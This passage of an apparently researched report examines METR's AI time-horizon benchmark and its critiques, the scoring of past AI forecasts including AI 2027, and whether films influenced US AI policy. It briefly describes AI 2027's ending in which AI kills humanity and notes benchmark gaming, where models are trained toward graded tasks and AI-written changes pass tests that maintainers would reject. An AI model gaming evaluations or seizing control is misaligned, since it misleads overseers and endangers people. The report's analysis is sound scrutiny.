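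A complete plateau would show up fairly soon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model a year from now should have a horizon ten times as long as today's. If its horizon were no longer than today's, the expected value would fall outside even an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. A return to a seven-month doubling time would be harder to detect. After a year, the horizon would be 3.3 times as long as today's, about a third of the expected length, and an interval that wide could still include the expected value.

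## Whether benchmark trends describe real work

Even if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an employer can't tell from that how much of the firm's work AI will soon take over, because METR's chart is based on a particular set of software tasks that a computer can grade. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, thinks the chart has become a meme, which "gains in popularity what it loses in precision". Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, puts some of the blame for the misunderstanding on METR, which left the original 2025 paper's careful qualifications out of its blog and tweets about it.

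### How people misread the hours

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR about the paper's limitations and the wrong conclusions people draw from it. One mistake is to think the horizon is how long an AI can keep working, when it is based on how long tasks take a person. Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work on their own for eight hours is easy to read that way.

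Another mistake is to apply the figure to all work. Kwa reports that horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because its vision is poor. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. These figures are nearly a year old and probably too low now, but they show how much horizons can differ between kinds of work at the same time.

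The measure may not apply to some kinds of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. But price did not correlate with the AI's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why. If longer jobs are no harder for an AI than shorter ones, job length can't describe the limit of what it can do.

A firm also can't safely hand over every job shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Kwa says some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate above 98 per cent, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR can't estimate a 99 per cent horizon, because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, a perfect AI would score 98 per cent and its 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

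Even the 80 per cent horizon is unreliable. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of an AI's results, so improvement only on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the AI's 80 per cent horizon. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the work automated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer used to correct an agent ten times a day, taking six minutes each time. A better agent needs correcting only five times a day, but its failures are more complicated and take 15 minutes each to fix. The engineer now spends 75 minutes a day on corrections instead of 60. To estimate how much time AI saves, METR would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the rest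 by hand.

Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret. An AI with a three-year horizon might replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's original tasks involve no conversation, so results on them can't show which.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR's standard analysis assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They fitted

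log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where *t* is the human time, α is an AI's ability and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and they required it never to fall. Under METR's assumption it would be a straight line. It came out close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

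A flexible curve always fits old data at least as well as a straight line, so Fithian and Nguyen tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They sorted the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, divided the families into five groups, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, which were proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the chart's figures for the GPT-4 era much more than its recent ones.

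Fithian and Nguyen also plotted the abilities α without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart therefore seems to track AIs' ability on these tasks well, even where its hours are misleading. Fithian and Nguyen add that the relationship between time and difficulty could bend again beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the data. Forecasts of month-long horizons assume that the relationship stays the same beyond that point.

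Their data also show that an AI either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 83 per cent of tasks, compared with the figure of about 60 per cent expected if the standard model were right and repeated attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50 per cent success rate would suggest, though a firm that learns which tasks its agent fails can stop assigning them.

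### The people who set the scale

The hours come from timing people, and critics doubt that METR timed the right people in the right way. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired, which would shorten every horizon. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after five hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes longer, and ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that counting failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how much they offset each other.

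Kwa's main defence is that such errors barely affect the growth rate, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. ErnestScribbler's check supports this, since the doubling time hardly changed.

This defence is stronger for the whole trend than for a single year. A 10,000-fold range is about 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but become gradually too long, reaching double the true figure for the longest. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, so the real doubling time is only 8 per cent longer than METR's estimate. But between February 2025 and February 2026, the best horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, or 3.6 doublings. If METR's times are right at one hour and double the true figure at twelve, only 2.6 of those doublings were real, and the doubling time for that year was 4.6 months instead of 3.3.

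Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem, noting that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Analysis choices also matter more for longer time horizons. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in early 2026, its estimates fell by up to 20 per cent for recent models and by less for older ones. The long-run trend is therefore much better established than the size of the recent acceleration.

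The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues the opposite, that METR understates progress. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so requiring a 50 per cent success rate at every length holds AI to a standard that people may not meet. The post instead looks for the task length at which an AI does as well as a person. The result in its title is about 845,000 years, which no one should take literally, because if two success curves run almost parallel, a tiny change in either greatly shifts the point where they cross. The post agrees that METR needs better human data, but says that a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

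### Tasks that are too tidy

In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of knowledge work. One of his main complaints is that the tasks behind the chart are unrealistic. Most come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company, whereas an engineer at work may have to find out what a colleague meant or why someone wrote a strange piece of code six years ago.

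METR anticipated part of this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ben West and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that might make real work different from benchmark tasks. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is the best evidence that using tidy tasks raises the measured time horizons without changing the trend, although a computer could mark even METR's messier tasks. METR also reports worse results when people judge the work as a whole. In one follow-up, it found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

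METR has also found exponential trends on other benchmarks. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that these benchmarks share the same faults, including unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long the tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. If he is right, the similar trends are weak evidence that AI is improving as fast at ordinary work.

*How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025 under the name shash42, shows how such training could distort the chart. METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the range of a few hours, and many were cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's horizon considerably by training on similar contests. METR's larger set of January 2026 makes this harder, but Kwa admits that the problem is general, because developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade. To avoid overstating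 AI's abilities, a benchmark therefore has to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard.

### Work that needs judgement

In their November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues included work that a computer can't easily mark. They asked AIs to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

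A year earlier, METR had rated every model's test designs on the same tasks "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". That is a real gain, but nobody can calculate a doubling time for AI progress from two verbal grades. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that METR has few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

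How quickly work can be checked matters most for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. A computer can test the code for an experiment within minutes. The choice of which experiment to run may not show results for a year, and by then it can be hard to tell a poor choice from bad luck. Companies can train AI intensively on work like writing code but have much less to train it on for work like choosing experiments. Epoch AI gave a similar reason for doubting that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics extends to other work.

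### What happens inside the companies

The best check on a benchmark is a record of real jobs, and OpenAI published one in November 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

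A 46 per cent success rate on jobs of about three hours at OpenAI implies a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. If a week is 40 hours, the benchmark horizon is between 15 and 20 times as long as the horizon for jobs at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, partly because staff chose which jobs to hand over. They probably kept back some that they expected an agent to fail, and if so, the gap across all their work is larger.

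Naam, an author and investor, made a more detailed comparison at an 80 per cent success rate. He estimated a benchmark horizon for each model that OpenAI and Google used internally from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. He converted each model's ECI score into hours to get the horizon expected from METR's chart, then divided this by the horizon in the company's own data. He did the same with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people.

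| Source of the expected 80 per cent horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's chart, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| METR's chart, for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

The first row is the fairest test of the chart because it compares each model with itself. The expected horizon in the second row is 26.7 hours, which implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal's adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, but the difference between 12 and 16 is minor compared with a 33-fold gap.

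Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting the ECI into hours adds error, and the figure of 33 is an extrapolation rather than a ratio of two measurements. But the rough comparison with a working week doesn't use the ECI and still shows a large gap. The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain some of the gap in the table's second row, but not in the first, because there Naam compares each company's models with their own expected horizons.

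The third objection, that some real jobs are impossible, is more serious. An employee may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed. If a quarter of real jobs of every length are impossible, no agent can complete 80 per cent of them, so every agent's 80 per cent horizon is zero.

OpenAI reports that its agents fail about a fifth of jobs that take a person 12 to 16 minutes, but only a little over half of those that take two to four hours. This slow rise suggests that many failures have little to do with length. They may come from vague requests, missing information or impossible jobs. The 33-fold gap therefore probably exaggerates how much less capable AI is at real work, but it is still a fair warning to employers, because their staff also make vague requests.

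METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before suggests larger effects on real work, but few people can check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Anthropic's faster rise on the ECI, but the ECI is itself made of benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

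### Which inferences hold

The chart is good evidence that AI has improved very quickly at self-contained software tasks with checkable answers. It can also show that one model is much better at them than another, though Kwa sees little point in caring about a lead of 10 or 20 per cent. He still stands by the paper's long-run doubling time of six to seven months and its forecast of a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. That date now looks late, because two more doublings at the current rate, from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, would reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027. But most month-long projects involve other people, so a horizon that long would not mean that AI could do a month of an employee's job.

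The benchmark trend also describes real work if the gap between the two is stable. If horizons for real jobs stay at one thirty-third of the benchmark's, they are about five doublings behind, and real work will follow the chart about 18 months later. If the gap keeps growing, real work is on a slower trend, and the chart becomes less useful each month for forecasting it.

OpenAI's data support both possibilities. If its agents' success rates follow METR's formula with natural logarithms and a slope of 1, a rise from 23 to 46 per cent on jobs of the same length means that their horizon grew 2.9-fold in seven months. The doubling time is then 4.6 months, which is close to METR's. It would be shorter with a gentler slope and longer with a steeper one. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. Both results can be true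 if agents are getting better at long jobs but still failing a persistent share of short ones.

Over a year, OpenAI could test whether benchmark trends describe real work by giving each new model the same sample of real jobs, excluding any that no person could complete. Its staff may currently be giving agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

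## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Researchers have been predicting when AI will reach particular abilities since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, and AI-written proofs of major theorems arrived in 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who advised Kubrick on *2001*, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

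People often cite these failures as a reason to discount today's forecasts, an argument that Muehlhauser (2016) examined for a foundation looking into the risks of advanced AI. But the famous failures may not be typical of early forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has six predictions from before 1980, and the people who made them probably did expect AI sooner than later forecasters did. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists in the 1970s, most correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, though hardly anyone quotes them.

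### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, using a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

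The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as both authors accept. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they had apparently read as "expert" recorded how someone had reached a prediction, for instance from a model or from unexplained authority. Good, Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Researchers working towards general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else.

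So the groups do differ, and the joke best fits the people most committed to the project. This doesn't mean they are wrong this time. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2012 was predicting 2032, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

### What three science fiction writers got right

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the same foundation, wanted a fairer sample than a list of famous mistakes. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they are famous for their stories rather than for being right. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb ignored the fiction and searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions. Scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

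The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 right, 29 wrong | 11 right, 4 wrong | 10 right, 11 wrong |
| Clarke | 129 right, 148 wrong | 85 right, 82 wrong | 14 right, 10 wrong |
| Heinlein | 19 right, 41 wrong | 14 right, 20 wrong | 1 right, 16 wrong |

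In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road. He and the two other writers were right in 44 per cent of their predictions overall. They were right in 51 per cent of those about what technology could do, but only 35 per cent of those about its effects on the economy or culture. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capabilities and effects would have helped them.

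Karnofsky thinks this record is fine for people who were mostly guessing. Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* concludes that futurists have done quite badly, and treats this as a reason to doubt long-range predictions made today. The scores can't show who is right, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same statements. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled in the author's average. Karnofsky also has a stake in the answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection to that claim is that futurists are always wrong.

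Kurzweil is a closer comparison for AI forecasters because he gave dates. Karnofsky reports that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or mostly true about as often as they were false or mostly false. Those for 2019 were false or mostly false almost three times as often as they were true or mostly true.

### *AI 2027* as a story

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. OpenBrain's AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the story's two endings the AI kills humanity, and in the other people keep control of it. The first ending is the takeover story familiar from science fiction, accompanied by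 research appendices. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and its readers came to include government officials.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the date in the title was earlier than the authors' best guesses. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. Co-author Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He saw nothing wrong with choosing the single most likely year as long as the authors said so. They did say so, but more people see a title than its caveats, and those who know only the title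 have an earlier date in mind than the authors did.

### The curve beneath the story

The supporting model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does an AI company's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as its human staff. In the simpler version, the forecasters extended METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it reached a length they thought sufficient. One forecaster chose six weeks and another ten years. They gave about a 40 per cent probability to exponential growth and another 40 per cent to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

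If the first doubling takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings on the faster curve take

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

months. However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*T*. The authors set *T* at 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table starts both curves at their figure of 15 minutes and leaves out a further assumption, that AI would speed up its own development.

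| Months from start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

A computational physicist who worked through the code in June 2025 objected that the authors had given almost no reason for choosing this curve over any other. The 45-month limit is the same whatever the starting point. When one reader set today's horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

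The error bars left out the uncertainty that mattered most, because the authors varied other inputs across many runs of the model but fixed the 10 per cent reduction and the 15-minute start in every run. A more elaborate version of the model used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves, although it appeared to rely on a curve fitted to benchmark scores. Lifland had already let the 10 per cent vary in an updated model that went online shortly before the critique appeared. The authors paid the critic $500 and agreed to correct several other mistakes. They still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to build a better model.

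The critic was right that the model mostly charted the forecasters' own expectations, but that doesn't make those expectations wrong. METR's 80 per cent horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. The disputed formula predicts that this rise would take just over 14 months, which is about how long it took. But steady doubling every four months fits those two readings equally well, and three years after the first reading it gives a horizon of 128 hours, compared with 9,900 under the formula.

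### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* included many figures so that people could check its predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that progress had been at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
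| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | rising, to 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | end of 2025 about where the scenario began |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was 72 per cent when the authors wrote, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Research speed-up was behind the forecast mainly because the authors decided that they had overestimated it at the start. Time horizons were on schedule compared with a central run of the model, but a third behind the curve in the published chart, which the authors had drawn wrongly.

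The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors weighted their predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors averaged by category instead, because they care more about what the computing power achieves, and got 58 to 66 per cent. To their credit, they led with a figure from this lower range.

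They judged most of the story's descriptions accurate. As predicted, personal assistants that could order food appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract users. But they acknowledge that some of the descriptions were already true when the story was published in April 2025. In the story, the leading AI company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

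By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as a working figure. The estimate rose partly because progress had sped up and partly because the team had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the SWE-bench score, one of the worst misses. The largest remaining error was in the prediction about public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey the team had chosen. The Chinese government had also not merged the country's AI projects; in the story, that happens in mid-2026.

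One later target looks out of reach. In a central run of the original model, the 80 per cent horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam read METR's chart as showing about 27 hours for the best model on 1 September. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 58 hours by the new year.

The authors moved their own dates later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier and announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some members had already been assuming this and others had not, so the new dates may not be directly comparable with the old ones.

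### Other dated records

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
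| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the starting figure was some months out of date, and the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

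People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later. A person's accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence that they are right about the next ten. Two people can agree on next December's test scores and disagree about what those scores will mean for the economy.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, later thought her forecast for the following year was much too low. In January 2026 her median estimate for the 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After Opus 4.6's result in February, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By November the longest horizon was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison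 is loose, but her January forecast may have been more accurate than her revision.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest regular record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and marks the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a score of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half a point for each partial hit. Among the predictions marked by July 2026, it scored 75 per cent on the AI industry and 63 per cent on research, but 38 per cent on both geopolitics and investment, though with only four predictions in each of those two groups. The misses often came true after the deadline. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model within a year, which happened later than that.

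Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* looked further ahead and predicted human-level AI by 2027. Two years later, the owner of a website that tracks such predictions rated eight of the essay's claims, marking three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in data centres had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He was wrong that freely downloadable models would fade, since Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models. AI companies' revenue, which had beaten the other forecasts, fell well short of his. The record is still thin because four of the eight claims, including those on human-level AI and the intelligence explosion, are undecided.

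### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics who date their predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had "held up pretty well", but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

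Brooks's best prediction about AI was that a new "next big thing" would succeed deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. Language models fitted this description in 2023. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what it would be. He had also expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, which he marks as too optimistic. A more generous judge might have counted this as correct, because ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since 2025.

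Brooks often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicts that no robot will help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. That prediction would still count as correct if the first such robot appeared in 2060. Predictions of this kind are wrong only if something arrives early, so they can reveal only where Brooks was too pessimistic.

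Brooks may have been wrong about driverless taxis. He predicted that no service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, and Waymo already does. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but work differently. Waymo's staff can still tell a confused car what to do, so he has a point that the cars aren't fully autonomous, but a passenger with nobody in the driver's seat might still say the prediction was wrong.

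His record supports scepticism about robots much more than scepticism about software. Household robots, delivery robots and dexterous hands have all progressed at least as slowly as he expected. Very few of his predictions concern what a program could do on a computer, where progress has been fastest.

### Which way the errors lean

Past forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Well-known forecasts of human-level AI, from Simon's to Kurzweil's, have tended to give dates that were too early, and so have forecasts about robots and governments. Recent forecasts of revenue and test scores have more often been too low, with SWE-bench the main exception. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows errors in both directions within one set of expert forecasts. The experts expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as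 well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so when the magazine checked. Someone who assumes every AI forecast is too early because Simon's was would therefore be right about laundry but wrong about programming.

Some of the early dates predicted for AI reflect who makes the predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction and more likely to work on AI. It estimates that these selection effects could make experts' predicted dates decades earlier.

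People also remember forecasts selectively. Alexander introduced Kokotajlo as the man who had forecast the years to 2026 in a 2021 blog post and "got it all right", then listed several errors. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China about two years later than they came, and had predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't happen. The post was still remarkable, but if a hundred people had written one, each with a one-in-fifty chance of doing so well, about two of them would now look like exceptional forecasters. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, because readers picked him out before they knew the result.

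In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews makes a similar selection, but of people whose bets on AI succeeded. He regrets having dismissed acquaintances who staked their careers on AI and became leading figures in it. He is less likely to remember anyone who made an equally confident bet on a technology that failed.

Kokotajlo's team, the State of AI Report and Brooks also graded their own predictions, and small choices in grading can change the score a lot. In the State of AI Report's latest batch, two of ten predictions were hits and five were partial hits, so the score is 20 per cent if partial hits count as zero and 45 per cent if they count as half. The State of AI Report and Brooks both publish the original wording of each prediction and the reason for each verdict, so readers can dispute the grading. No scorecard can include the predictions that people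 considered but decided not to make. Brooks nearly predicted in 2018 that Bitcoin would fall to $200, and readers know this only because he told them.

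## Whether fiction has shaped government decisions on AI

Government officials were among the early readers of *AI 2027*, but reading it does not mean they acted on it. A story can influence a decision in three ways. It can prompt a question for experts to answer, supply a comparison that makes a danger seem vivid or silly, or supply the content of a rule, so that a law guards against something that has happened only in fiction. The third use mistakes fiction for evidence, unlike the first, which leaves the answer to experts.

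### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best-documented case concerns computer security. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts a game that the computer plays with real missiles, nearly causing a nuclear war. MEL Magazine, which interviewed people who were at the screening, describes Reagan retelling the plot four days later to cabinet members and congressmen, some of whom were trying not to smirk.

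Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Kaplan (2016), a historian of cyber war, writes that Vessey told Reagan a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials spent the next 15 months on memos and studies, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking and quotes its demand for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting government systems.

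The screening, the question and the directive are well documented. The claim that each led to the next rests mainly on Kaplan, whom the other accounts cite. It is plausible because the events came close together and Vessey's answer explains why the work went ahead. Specialists already knew of the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had described it in 1967. The writers of *WarGames* consulted him, and their film brought his warning to the president, whom experts had not reached.

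The film probably affected when the government acted more than what it decided. *WarGames* shows two dangers, a hacker and a computer that nearly launches missiles by itself. The directive dealt with hacking, the danger that Vessey had confirmed.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) carried the AP report on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

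Two days later, an article in Fortune quoted the same remark from Reed and said that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, though Reed had not said that the film led to it. Reed was in a good position to know, since he led the work on the order, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. He also had a reason to tell a good anecdote, because he was promoting the order to the press.

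The film probably didn't start the administration's work on AI policy, because the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, nine months before the film opened. According to the AP report, Biden also heard scientists, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, explain what AI could do for physics and flood forecasting. Most of the order has no counterpart in the film. The order covered privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition as well as safety (White House, 2024).

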